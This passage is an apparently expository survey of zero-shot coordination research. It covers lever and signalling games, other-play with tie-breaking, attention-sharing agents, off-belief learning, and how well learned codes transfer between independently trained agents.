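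Blume and Gneezy measured what people noticed by having them play against themselves as well as against others, in five sessions of 30 people. In self-play, a person makes two choices on separately turned discs and wins if the choices match, so they don't have to wonder how intelligent a partner is. Some participants failed to coordinate even with themselves, which shows that they had not found the unique sector. Others behaved differently when they had a partner, which suggests that they had found it but did not trust the partner to find it. The unique sector was easier to find when the black sectors were apart.

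In another part of the experiment, players could reason from an earlier choice, as they could from a first miss. One player could take a separate payment instead of playing the disc game. The payment was at least the average winnings from both picking black, but less than the winnings from a sure match, so choosing the game hinted that the player had seen the unique sector. People did send this signal, and partners who knew the other player had chosen the game picked the unique sector more often than players in the basic version.

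### Which learning rule the partner uses

Goyal and Janssen object that an optimal rule for learning to coordinate doesn't settle what a rational individual should do. Team reasoning can produce several best joint plans, and two well-meaning players may then carry out parts of different ones. Haller and Crawford assume that players follow an optimal pair of strategies, but Goyal and Janssen reply that choosing the same pair is a coordination problem too. They conclude that some conventions must exist before people can learn new ones.

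The four-lever game shows how this can go wrong. After a first miss, two used and two unused levers remain, and every mixture of returning and exploring takes two more rounds on average. Suppose the players first pull levers A and B, and then one returns to A while the other tries C. Each lever now has a different history: A has been pulled twice, B only in the first round, C only in the second, and D never. The players could meet at any of them, but a player who goes to "the newest lever" (C) will miss a partner who goes to "the lever nobody has pulled" (D).

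Kuusisto and Rönnholm reply that the problem disappears when only one rule is optimal. They proved that exactly one rule has the lowest average for each number of levers except four. They argue that rational players should therefore adopt that rule. It is focal because it is the only best one, much as the 0.9 lever is focal because its payoff is unique.

Goyal and Janssen had found unique solutions for far fewer games, only the one with three levers and, if players care little enough about later rounds, the one with five. The results differ because Kuusisto and Rönnholm's game ends at the first match, while Haller and Crawford's players keep playing after it and can use a first success in more than one way.

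Even when each goal has a unique best rule, the players must agree on the goal. With seven levers, wait-or-move is the only rule with the lowest average number of rounds, and loop avoidance is the only one with the earliest guaranteed finish. If one player cares about the average and the other about the guarantee, they are certain to miss in the second round, because one returns to a used lever while the other tries an unused one. The same conflict arises for every larger odd number of levers. With three or five levers, loop avoidance is best by both measures.

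The reply also assumes that the partner can find the rule. In the three-lever game, a player who suspects that the partner will toss a coin between the two used levers faces the same calculation as with the disc. The unused lever is the better choice only if more than a third of partners would pull it.

Players might learn their partner's rule by watching. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by the laws of probability will eventually predict each other's play. Goyal and Janssen discuss this theorem, which has the demanding requirement that players' initial beliefs give some weight to what actually happens.

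Suppose a partner always pulls the right-hand of two levers, but the player is certain that the partner will eventually switch to the left one for good. Before each round, as long as the partner has not yet switched, the player puts the chance of a switch in that round at two thirds. The player pulls the left lever forever and never matches, because they take each pull on the right as a short delay before the switch. If the player had initially given even a 1% chance to the partner always pulling right, four rounds would have been enough to change their mind.

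A player cannot avoid the problem by giving every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many strategies and only countably many can have one. Goyal and Janssen argue that players therefore need a shared sense of which strategies are normal, and that this is again a convention. Their argument shows that probability theory can't supply the starting beliefs, but people may still have them. Most people would probably consider "always right" before a long list of delayed switches.

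### Coordinating through a partner's attention

Benintendi and colleagues gave the agents in their five-card game a shared history without letting them see each other's picks. After seven practice steps, each agent makes a final choice in private, and only that choice affects the score.

Each agent sees the five cards, a signal that distinguishes practice from the final choice, and a map of the attention in its partner's neural network at the previous step. The training program shuffles the cards' positions and colours separately for each agent. The agents point to cards during practice, but neither sees which cards its partner chooses.

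The map is useful only because the program translates it. If an agent attends to the card in its second position and that card is in its partner's fifth position, the partner's map shows attention on the fifth. Each agent can therefore identify the card its partner is attending to, even though they share no names for positions or colours. Players in Haller and Crawford's theory can likewise find their partner's last lever on their own list.

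The agents that matched strangers 82% of the time gradually settled their attention on the same card over the practice steps. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the partner's map, the agents did no better than chance. They also scored at chance when they kept the map but did not get the training that directed attention to cards, because a stranger could not interpret the signal. An earlier method, which only rewarded agents for attending to the same place, produced perfect scores with training partners but chance scores with strangers.

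The tie would allow an even higher score if the agents could see each other's pointing. With five cards, loop avoidance guarantees a match by the third step, and the agents could then choose the matched card at the end. Even wait-or-move would fail only about 0.6% of the time after seven practice steps and a final choice. But the agents had to learn from scratch how to read and steer attention, which is a less direct signal than a pick.

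The method also helped in a foraging game in which two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and collecting each apple took both agents. Several apples were often equally good targets. Agents with the attention signal scored 0.446 with strangers and 0.460 with training partners, compared with 0.229 and 0.356 for ordinary self-play agents. Agents trained with other-play alone tended to attend to their own surroundings and did not commit to a common apple in time.

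In a version of Overcooked, the agents could share attention only where their fields of view overlapped, which happened in about 262 of 400 steps. Cross-play scores averaged 132 with the signal and 117 with other-play alone, a smaller gain relative to the variation between runs. The training also relied on a detector that marked which objects mattered, so the agents did not have to learn this themselves. Benintendi and colleagues tested the method only between artificial agents. A human partner would have to provide some substitute for the attention map, such as gaze direction.

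## The two-round lever game: when ways of breaking a tie are themselves tied

Goyal and Janssen objected that players who want to learn from a shared history must first agree on how to use it. Treutlein and colleagues found a small game in which this problem makes other-play fail. Two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, without conferring. In each round they gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 point if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

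### Repeat or switch

Without labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time. If they don't match, each lever has been pulled once and neither stands out. They can then do no better than choose at random again, so they score 0 on average in the second round.

If they match, one lever does stand out, because both players have just pulled it. Suppose each player repeats it with probability r and otherwise switches. They match again with probability r² + (1 − r)², which gives an average second-round score of (2r − 1)². This score reaches its maximum of 1 when both players always repeat (r = 1) or both always switch (r = 0). Switching works as well as repeating because there are only two levers, so "the other lever" also identifies a single lever.

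Two repeaters, or two switchers, score 2 in total if they match in the first round and average −1 if they miss, so they average 0.5 overall. A repeater and a switcher score 1 − 1 = 0 if they match in the first round and average −1 if they miss, so they average −0.5 overall.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Player repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Player switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

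This is a matching game in which the players choose between rules instead of levers. If a training method produces repeaters with probability α and switchers otherwise, agents from separate runs score 0.5(2α − 1)² on average. When α is one half, the score is 0, the same as if players ignored the first round and chose at random in both rounds. Even at α = 0.9, the score is only 0.32.

### Why other-play leaves the tie in place

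In this game, other-play's relabellings can swap the levers, the players, or both. Each relabelling applies to the whole game, so if lever 1 becomes lever 2 in the first round, it is also lever 2 in the second. This means relabelling doesn't change whether a player repeats or switches. Each rule therefore scores 0.5 under other-play, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that no policy can score higher.

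Hu and colleagues argued that designers without shared labels should all use other-play, but they implicitly assumed that other-play has only one best policy. In the two-round game, it has two incompatible ones. A method that sometimes produces repeaters and sometimes produces switchers meets every requirement of other-play, yet its agents do worse with strangers than they could.

One could try to remove the tie by also allowing relabellings that swap the levers in the second round only. These would turn repeaters into switchers, so the players could use neither rule. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection has this effect when Treutlein and colleagues apply it to such games, because it treats a player's choice after each possible history as a separate set of actions. The players must then choose at random in both rounds.

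This remedy also prevents coordination that needs no arbitrary choice. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a ten-lever version. After a match, "a different lever" could mean any of nine, so repeating the same lever is the only best rule. Players who repeat after a match and return to one of the two used levers after a miss average −0.7, while players who choose at random in both rounds average −1.6.

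Whether the best rules conflict depends on the number of levers, and the same calculation can be done for other numbers.

| Levers | Best average score | Conflict between best rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | After a match: repeat or switch |
| 3 | 0.67 | None |
| 4 | −0.25 | After a miss: return to the used levers or try the unused ones |
| 5 | −0.4 | None |
| 10 | −0.7 | None |

A third lever makes the game easier. Repeating becomes the only best rule after a match, and players can meet at the single unused lever after a miss. A fourth lever brings back a conflict, this time after a miss, because two levers have been used and two have not.

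Making every training run reach the same policy doesn't solve the problem either. Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough entropy bonus makes all runs reach the same policy in an idealised form of training. But swapping the levers in the second round alone would turn repeating into switching without changing any score or bonus. A policy that every run reaches must therefore repeat or switch with equal probability, even after a match, so the agents would score 0 despite being fully compatible.

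### The label-free coordination problem

To say precisely what other-play fails to do, Treutlein and colleagues gave a formal definition of the task that Hu and colleagues had described in words. They call it the label-free coordination problem. Several designers use the same training method, written σ, on the same game, but each receives a copy with randomly chosen names for the players, states, actions and observations. With two designers, the method's score is

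U(σ) = E [ J( f₁(π)₁, f₂(ρ)₂ ) ]

Here π is the team the first designer trains on one copy of the game, and ρ is the team the second designer trains on another. The maps f₁ and f₂ translate the two teams' policies back into the names used in the original game. If there are several correct translations, each map is chosen at random from them. The first player from one team then plays with the second player from the other, and J is their average payoff. E averages over the random copies, the random translations and the chance events in training.

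The problem is to find the method σ with the highest U. If the method is meant for many games, its score is the average over those games.

The designers need a way of choosing between rules that picks the same rule however the copies are labelled. Agreeing on a random seed would not be enough, because they would be training on differently labelled copies, and the same seed could produce a repeater on one copy and a switcher on the other.

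### Choosing a rule with a random network

Treutlein and colleagues call their solution other-play with tie-breaking. Each designer does the following:

1. Train K policies with other-play, using a different random seed for each.
2. Play 2,048 games with each policy, relabelling the players' policies at random.
3. Rewrite the record of each game without its labels, by replacing the first action that appears with 0, the next new one with 1, and so on. A player who repeats now has the record 0, 0, and one who switches has 0, 1, whatever the levers were called.
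4. Feed each record into a neural network that turns it into a number, and average the numbers for each policy.
5. Keep the policy with the highest average.

All the designers use the same untrained network with random weights. The numbers it outputs have no meaning, but they rank repeating and switching in the same order for every designer. Treutlein and colleagues compare the network to a hash function, which computer scientists use to assign a key to each piece of data.

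Other-play with tie-breaking is provably an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem if the tie-breaking function meets two conditions. It must always pick a single winner, counting policies that become identical under random relabelling as one, and it must pick corresponding winners in differently labelled copies of a game.

The proof first shows that two designers who use the same method cannot beat the highest other-play score. Because the labels are random, the designers play like a team with a symmetry-respecting policy, and no such team can exceed that score. Designers who share a tie-breaking function reach it because their agents always follow the same rule. No designer can then do better by changing methods alone.

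To test the method, they trained 320 policies with other-play and divided them into ten groups of 32, each representing a separate designer. Of the policies, 51% followed one of the two rules and 49% followed the other. The table gives the average score between designers when each chose from K policies. The last column gives the expected score if the two rules are equally common and the network always ranks one above the other. A designer then ends up with the lower-ranked rule only if all K policies follow it.

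| Policies to choose from (K) | Measured score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With K = 1 there is only one policy to choose from, so the first row shows ordinary other-play. Eight policies were enough to reach the best possible score. The method works only if at least one of the policies uses the winning rule, which is easy to achieve when there are two rules and each appears half the time. A game with many rare rules would require far more training.

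### An agreed tie-break is another convention

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider their optimal solution a good one. Zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary agreements made in advance, and sharing a random network is such an agreement. Of the 20 random networks they tried, only 4 ranked repeating above switching. Designers who shared any one of these networks would coordinate, but if each designer drew one of the 20 at random, they would favour the same rule only 68% of the time and score 0.18 on average.

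The method could still be practical where a central authority can recommend one tie-breaking function to everybody. It would then help in many games, including ones the authority had never seen. But if designers can share a random network, they could presumably share a set of labels too.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the label-free problem is the wrong target for research, because its optimal solutions include the kind of arbitrary choice that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They propose letting designers agree on high-level ideas for a training method, but not on details such as seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between the two is vague and leave a formal definition to future work.

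Hayler and colleagues tested something close to this proposal with language models. They gave every model the same short set of principles in plain language, instructing it to avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace and any role assignment that the players could reverse. This lowered the rate of coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

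The principles also led the models to keep choosing a safe option in games where partners could have established a useful convention during play. The two-round lever game shows why such a principle can go too far. After a match, repeating and switching are equivalent conventions. A player who rejected each because the other would work as well would toss a coin and give up the half point that either rule would earn.

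### A game with no sensible tie-break

Treutlein and colleagues' second objection is that sometimes no policy that is optimal under other-play is a sensible choice. Their example, the asymmetric lever game, has three rounds and three levers. In the first two rounds, the players gain 1 point if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 point otherwise. In the third round, they gain 1 point if the first player pulls lever 3, and the second player's choice doesn't matter.

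The third round is easy, but it gives the players different roles. After a miss in the first round, they can guarantee a match with a rule such as "the second player moves to the first player's lever". They couldn't do this in the two-round game because nothing distinguished one player from the other.

The best policies therefore have to specify whether to repeat or switch after a match and which player moves after a miss. Two agents who agree on both choices score 2 on average, those who agree on only one score 1, and those who agree on neither score 0. Other-play produced all four combinations. The most common, with 44% of the policies, was to repeat after a match and have the second player move after a miss. Agents from separate runs averaged 0.90 with ordinary other-play and 1.97 when each designer used 32 policies and a shared tie-breaking function.

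By the standard of the label-free problem, 1.97 is almost perfect. But Treutlein and colleagues think the choice of which player moves is arbitrary, and that the players should toss coins after a miss. One designer might reason that the player with the extra task should stay put, and another that this player should move because it already stands out.

Two players who repeat after a match and toss coins after a miss average 1.5. Other-play scores each policy by pairing it with a partner who follows the same rule. A firm rule about who moves scores 2 on this measure, so other-play will never choose the coin-tossing policy. No tie-breaking function can choose it either, since it is not among the tied policies.

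If partners are equally likely to follow either rule, every choice after a miss earns 0 on average in the second round, so tossing a coin earns no more on average than following a firm rule. The coin's advantage is that it averages 0 with any partner, whereas a firm rule earns 1 with some partners and −1 with others. If most partners are known to favour one rule, following that rule is better than tossing a coin. About 60% of the trained policies had the second player move, and Treutlein and colleagues mention that designers could break the tie by choosing whichever policy their training produces most often.

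### A shared preference for simplicity

A tie-break need not be arbitrary if all the designers already share some preference. Treutlein and colleagues think repeating is the reasonable rule in the two-round game, and they suggest that a general preference for simplicity could justify it. "Do the same again" seems simpler than "do the opposite", and unlike switching, it also works with more than two levers.

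Some evidence suggests that people have such a preference. Nearly all the pairs in Shih and colleagues' experiment kept to an agreed arm when the same tie returned. In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2014) developed a theory in which rational players of certain repeated games favour strategies that are simple and efficient. Strategies are efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Their experiments supported many aspects of the theory.

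Networks trained with other-play, however, became repeaters and switchers almost equally often, so the training method did not favor the simpler rule. Designers would have to build a preference for simplicity into the method, and they would all need to measure simplicity the same way, because a rule that is short in one programming language can be long in another.

Designers might also disagree about what is natural. Hayler and colleagues found that when two language models had to give a meaning to an arbitrary signal, GPT-5.2 called one meaning natural, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the opposite meaning and justified it the same way. A shared preference for what seems natural doesn't help if the players find different things natural.

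The preference for simplicity therefore seems a good reply for the two-round game but a weak one for the asymmetric game, because "the first player moves" and "the second player moves" are equally simple.

### When a slight conflict of interest helps

Economists knew about the clash between repeating and switching long before researchers began training agents with other-play. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studied pairs who play a coordination game twice and want to choose different actions, as when a phone call is cut off and one person should ring back while the other waits. After they succeed, they can keep their roles in the next round, which Bhaskar calls the bourgeois convention, or swap them, which he calls the egalitarian convention.

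If each player gets 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, two players average a total of 1.25 over the two rounds if they share a convention and 0.75 if they don't. (Bhaskar's table gives 1.5 for the first case, but he puts the chance of success in the second round at 3/4, and adding the first round's 1/2 gives 1.25.) These are the same results as in the two-round lever game, on a different scale.

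Bhaskar used this example to criticise Haller and Crawford's theory of how players use precedents. Haller and Crawford had noted that players who find a successful pair of actions can either repeat it or alternate. Bhaskar replied that this choice leaves the players with the same coordination problem "one level higher". Players who repeat or alternate with equal probability behave exactly like players who ignore the past.

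He then found that a slight conflict of interest can resolve the problem. Suppose that when the players choose different actions, the one who takes action A receives 2 and the other receives 1, and that both receive 0 if they choose the same action. This is no longer a cooperative game, since the players' payoffs differ, but both still want to coordinate.

If the players will keep their roles in the second round, whoever gets A first gets it again, so both have a strong reason to try for A in the first round, and they often collide. If they will exchange roles, a first-round success gives each of them 3 in total, no matter who gets A first. Neither has a reason to insist on A, so they choose each action half the time.

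| Convention after a success | Probability that each player tries A first | Chance of success in round one | Average total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep roles | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| Exchange roles | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.83 |

The conflict gives both players a reason to prefer exchanging roles, so the two conventions are no longer tied. In a sense, this is the opposite of the simplest answer to the lever game, which is to repeat what worked. Bhaskar thought that players with limited powers of reasoning might be able to follow only the bourgeois convention.

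Any conflict breaks the tie, but when the conflict is small, exchanging roles has little advantage. If the better role gives 1.01 points instead of 2, exchanging roles earns each player only about 0.00003 points more on average than keeping them, while players with different conventions lose about half a point each. Perfect reasoners can still use the tiny advantage to coordinate, but real players might not notice it or might not trust their partner to act on it.

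Adding more rounds can also bring the tie back. Suppose the players succeed in the first of four rounds and count every round equally. To share the better role fairly, the player who had it first must have it in exactly one of the remaining three rounds, and all three choices are equally fair. A slight preference for earlier payoffs breaks this tie. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the fairest plan gives that player the better role in rounds one and four, and the other player in rounds two and three.

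Bhaskar proved that when the number of rounds is finite, there is a single best convention for almost every rate at which players discount later payoffs. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) extended the analysis to the hawk-dove game, a model of two animals competing for a resource. If the game never ends, the best convention is unique only when a payoff in the next round is worth at most half as much as the same payoff now. More patient players can share the better role equally in infinitely many ways, and they can't use the payoffs to choose among them.

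## Signals with interchangeable meanings

In the lever games, both players knew the same things and only had to match. In other games, one player often knows something the other needs, and an action can serve as a message. Each message has to mean the same thing to both players, but if the messages are interchangeable, the rules don't determine which message has which meaning.

Lewis modelled this with the signalling game. A sender sees which of k equally likely states the world is in and sends one of k signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks one of k actions. Both win if the action fits the state. The signals have no prior meaning, and sending one doesn't reduce either player's payoff. According to *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020), even quite simple learners can find an efficient code if they play together for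 long enough. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that meaning emerges when the players break the symmetry by converging on one of the possible codes.

### Counting the codes

In a perfect code, each state has its own signal. The first state can take any of the k signals, the second any of the remaining k − 1, and so on, which gives k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes.

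Suppose a sender and a receiver from different teams have each learned one of these codes at random. They have the same code with probability 1/k!. But a single message gets through as long as their codes agree on the signal sent. This happens with probability 1/k, because the signal is equally likely to mean any of the k states to the receiver.

| Signals (k) | Perfect codes | Codes agree completely | A given message gets through | No message gets through |
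|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/5 | 11/30 |

With two signals, the codes are either identical or opposite, so strangers understand everything or nothing. With three, they understand all the messages one time in six, exactly one message half the time, and none a third of the time. They never understand exactly two, because if they agree on two meanings, they must also agree on the third. On average, strangers agree on the meaning of one signal, however many signals there are.

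If each message is rewarded separately, five interchangeable signals are as hard for strangers to coordinate on as five levers, even though there are 120 possible codes. If a single misunderstanding ruins the result, the game is as hard as one with 120 levers. Adding receivers has the same effect as adding players to the lever game. If N − 1 receivers each have their own code, they all understand a given message with probability 1/k^(N−1).

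Learning a stranger's code of k signals is a little easier than learning k separate conventions, because once the receiver knows what one signal means, no other signal can have that meaning. A receiver who finds out the true state after every guess makes an average of 0.5 mistakes while learning a code of two signals, 1.2 with three and 2.7 with five. Learning to break five unrelated ties with five options each would take an average of 4 mistakes.

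### Signals with different costs

When signals take no effort to send, strangers have no basis for choosing the same code, but physical signals often do take effort. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that communicates by moving, where some movements use more energy than others. If some meanings also come up more often, the code that uses the least energy assigns the lowest-energy movements to the most common meanings, and two strangers can each work this out independently.

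The test had five goals and 17 signals. One signal had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with a different cost for each group. The table shows how much probability a receiver placed on the right goal, on average, when the sender came from a separate training run.

| | Goals equally common | Some goals more common |
|---|---|---|
| **Free signals** | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| **Costly signals** | 0.20 | 0.93 |

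The 0.20 is the 1/k from the calculation above. Costs alone don't help, because when all the goals are equally common, every way of pairing them with costs has the same average cost. Unequal frequencies alone help little. A receiver who ignored the signals and always named the most common goal would have scored 0.44.

Even in the successful version, the four signals within each group were equally good. Self-play agents gave individual signals their own meanings and scored 0.95 with their training partners but only 0.24 with new partners. The agents that scored 0.93 could give all four signals in a group the same meaning, because the cost was enough to identify the goal.

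Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and Bullard and colleagues also removed this requirement. Their method trains several teams and looks for relabellings that turn one successful team's policy into another's. It then trains new teams with other-play on those relabellings, and repeats the process until agents from different teams score about as well together as agents who trained together.

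### The cat-or-dog game

Players can also avoid an arbitrary code by paying to show the evidence itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced a small game of this kind in *Off-Belief Learning*, and Forkel and colleagues later used it with slightly different payoffs, which are the ones given here. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She has four options:

- switch a light on, for free;
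- switch it off, for free;
- reveal the pet to Bob, at a cost of 3; or
- bail out, which ends the game with 1 point.

Unless Alice has bailed out, Bob then either guesses the pet or bails out himself for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The players share all the points.

The table gives the average total for each of Alice's policies with three kinds of Bob, all of whom guess correctly if they see the pet.

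| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob bails if he sees only the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Alice reveals the pet** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Alice bails out** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two codes are interchangeable. Swapping the cat and the dog turns one code into the other, and so does swapping "on" and "off". Doing both swaps leaves each code unchanged, so the game has four relabellings (counting the one that changes nothing) but only two codes.

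Agents from separate self-play runs average 0 when paired, if each code is equally likely. Under other-play, both codes also score 0 and revealing scores 7, so the agents reveal. This is 3 points less than they would score with a shared convention.

Alice should signal only if she is confident about Bob's code. If he reads "on" as cat with probability q, using "on" for cat earns 20q − 10 on average, which is more than the 7 she gets from revealing only if q is above 0.85. Signalling to strangers would be even worse with more animals. With five animals and five free signals, strangers who guessed by their own codes would average −6, while revealing would still earn 7.

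### When revealing stops being worthwhile

If revealing carries a penalty of c points, it earns 10 − c when Bob guesses correctly. Without a shared code, the best alternative is bailing out, which earns 1 point. Revealing is therefore worthwhile when c is below 9.

Forkel and colleagues also studied a version in which revealing costs 8. Revealing is still the best choice for strangers, since it earns 2, but only if Bob almost never guesses wrong. If he guesses wrong with probability e after seeing the pet, revealing earns 10 − 20e − c, which exceeds 1 only if e is below (9 − c)/20. Alice therefore does better by revealing if Bob's error rate is below 30% when revealing costs 3, but it must be below 5% when revealing costs 8.

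This is a problem for training with an entropy bonus, which prevents arbitrary choices by making agents act more randomly. When such training settles, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α), where value is the action's average payoff and α is the size of the bonus. With α = 8.1, if Bob sees the cat, he says "cat" only 71% of the time, bails out 23% of the time and says "dog" 6% of the time. His move is worth 6.7 points on average. Revealing is then worth 3.7 points to Alice if it deducts 3 points, and −1.3 if it deducts 8.

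In the version with a cost of 3, a bonus of 8.1 or more made the trained agents fully compatible, and Alice's most probable action was to reveal. With a bonus of 7.9 or less, Bob still attached an arbitrary meaning to the light. In the version with a cost of 8, a bonus large enough to prevent private codes also made Alice prefer to bail out. By the formula above, she would prefer to reveal only if the bonus were below about 4, which is too small to prevent private codes. Taking each agent's most probable action after training doesn't fix this, because Alice learned her preference when Bob was unreliable.

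### Off-belief learning

In ordinary self-play, Bob takes the light being on to mean "cat" because Alice turns it on for cats, and Alice turns it on for cats because Bob reads it that way. The opposite code is equally stable.

Off-belief learning breaks the circle by separating beliefs about the past from expectations about the future. It starts with a fixed reference policy, π₀, which usually chooses at random. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, by choosing the best action on two assumptions: that π₀ chose all past actions, and that π₁ will choose all future ones. The value of a position is therefore

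V(h) = Σ_s P(s | h, π₀) × V^π₁(s)

Here h is what the player has seen, and s is a full history of the game consistent with h. P is the probability of s if everyone has followed π₀, and V^π₁(s) is the average payoff from s onward if everyone follows π₁.

In the cat-or-dog game, the reasoning runs backwards from Bob's move:

1. Bob sees that the light is on. A random Alice switches it on equally often for cats and dogs, so he still gives each pet a probability of one half. Guessing earns 0 on average, and he bails out for 1.
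2. Bob sees the cat. The pet is a cat even if Alice revealed it at random, so he guesses "cat" and earns 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to act as in the first two steps. Either signal is worth 1 to her, bailing out is worth 1 and revealing is worth 7, so she reveals.

Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy, where "grounded" means that the policy relies on what an action shows directly and not on what a partner might have meant by it. The reference policy doesn't have to be random, because any reference policy that ignores private information leads to the same beliefs.

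Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy leads to exactly one π₁. The proof relies on slight randomness in the agent's choices, which gives equally good actions equal probabilities.

They tested the method on their original version of the game, in which revealing the pet subtracts 5 points and bailing out earns 0.5. They trained ten agents with each method and paired every Alice with every Bob. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. Agents trained with off-belief learning revealed the pet and scored 5, whether or not they had trained with their partner.

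Cognitive hierarchy methods, which also begin with a random player, did worse. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random in the future as well, even after he sees the cat. She therefore sees no reason to give up reward to inform him, and bails out. At higher levels, the agents adopted arbitrary codes and never learned to reveal the animal.

Off-belief learning can be repeated, with each new policy serving as the reference for the next. This lets agents draw some inferences from a partner's choices. For example, a partner who avoids a move that seems good may know a reason against it. In the cat-or-dog game, repetition should change nothing, because Alice nearly always reveals the pet, and in the rare cases when she doesn't, she still uses "on" equally often for cats and dogs. In practice, the runs began to differ at higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to errors that grow from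 level to level because some situations occur too rarely for the agents to learn them accurately.

A small error is enough to create a complete code. Suppose the reference Alice happens to use "on" for 53% of cats and 47% of dogs, and "off" for the rest. In the original version, a Bob who sees the light on guesses "cat", because that earns 0.6 on average and bailing out earns only 0.5. The new Alice can then signal without losing any reward and earn 10. A run with the opposite error would produce the opposite code.

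The method also needs players to move in turn. In the one-round matching game there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and may settle on either button. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering simultaneous moves and hiding each from the other player until both have moved. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random. This makes the answer unique, but not always good. In the lever game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, the second player would earn slightly more against a random partner by pulling one of the nine. The first player would expect this and also pull one of the nine, so they would average 0.11 instead of 0.9.

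How much a grounded policy gives up depends on how much useful information the players can show directly. If revealing reduced the reward by more than 9, off-belief learning would bail out and earn 1, while partners with a code would still earn 10. Hanabi offers far more direct information, and off-belief learning scored nearly 21 of 25 points there without any conventions.

### Placing blocks: a rule and a code in one task

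Shih and colleagues combined rule-dependent and convention-dependent behaviour in a small task with two players, a red block and a blue block. A goal picture shows where each block belongs on a two-by-two grid, but only player 1 sees it. Player 1 controls the red block and player 2 the blue one. They alternate for six turns, starting with player 1, and each can see where the other puts a block. On a turn, a player can move their block to any free cell, take it off the grid or pass. Each block in the right place at the end earns 10 points, so the maximum score is 20.

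Player 1 can use the first turn as a signal. For example, putting the red block in the top left corner might mean that the blue block belongs in the top right. Player 2 places the blue block on the second turn, and player 1 still has two turns to move the red block to its proper place.

Placing the red block correctly is rule-dependent, since the picture shows where it goes, but reading the first move is convention-dependent. If each of the four cells stands for a different blue position, there are 4! = 24 possible codes. A player 1 who always places the red block correctly, but whose partner is equally likely to use any of these codes, would average 10 + 10/4 = 12.5 points.

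The trained agent was player 1, so it had to learn how each partner interpreted its first move. Shih and colleagues designed some partners by hand, each with a fixed interpretation of that move, and produced others by self-play. They trained the agent with three hand-designed or six self-play partners and tested it with six new ones of either kind. For a given blue position, any of four first moves might be right, but three partners can show at most three of them, so the agent could not learn a perfectly even average from three partners.

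The agent had the same modules and penalty as in the bandit game. With the penalty, it adapted to both kinds of new partner better than the alternatives did. The strongest penalty tested also brought the task module closest to the true averages.

Shih and colleagues then changed the rule but kept the code. The red block now belonged in either of the two cells that were white in the picture, while the blue block's place stayed the same. The agent with the penalty again did better than the modular agent without it when playing the new task with partners it knew from the old one. The new rule gives player 1 two equally good cells for the red block, but this adds no tied context, because player 2 doesn't have to match that choice. As in the bandit game, Shih and colleagues made the hand-designed partners keep their old readings.

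### Whether learned signals reach new partners

In the simplest case, agents use fixed codes that differ only by a relabelling. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, found that the codes of trained agents can differ by more than that. In their simulation, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. At every step, the drone can send one of four symbols. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs separately, then tested all 600 combinations of a drone from one pair with a vehicle from another.

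The agents succeeded 98% of the time with their own partners and 14.4% with strangers. If their codes had been perfect and had differed only in their labels, the expected success rate with strangers would have been about 25%. Vehicles trained without messages never reached the goal, but a hand-written controller that used no messages succeeded 24% of the time, more often than the agents did with strangers.

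Chauhan and Bera tried to translate between the codes by relabelling the symbols. The best translation closed at most 23% of the gap between partners and strangers. A deliberately scrambled translation closed about 9%, so part of that improvement may not come from matching the symbols correctly. The symbols carried information about both the goal's sector and the direction in which the vehicle needed to steer, and different pairs probably mixed these in different ways. If so, relabelling could not turn one code into another, and four symbols would allow more than 4! = 24 incompatible conventions. The experiment used one family of training methods, so other learners might produce codes that are easier to translate.

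Signals that resemble their meanings transfer much better between agents that have not trained together. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), a sender saw an image and drew a line sketch, and a receiver had to pick an image of the same kind out of ten, so chance was 10%. Kim trained 16 separate groups at each group size and paired senders from one group with receivers from another. With handwritten digits, these pairs succeeded 23% of the time when each agent had trained only with itself, and 90% of the time when the groups had 256 members. With small colour photographs, which were also harder for agents from the same group, success rose from 16% to 46% at a group size of 64.

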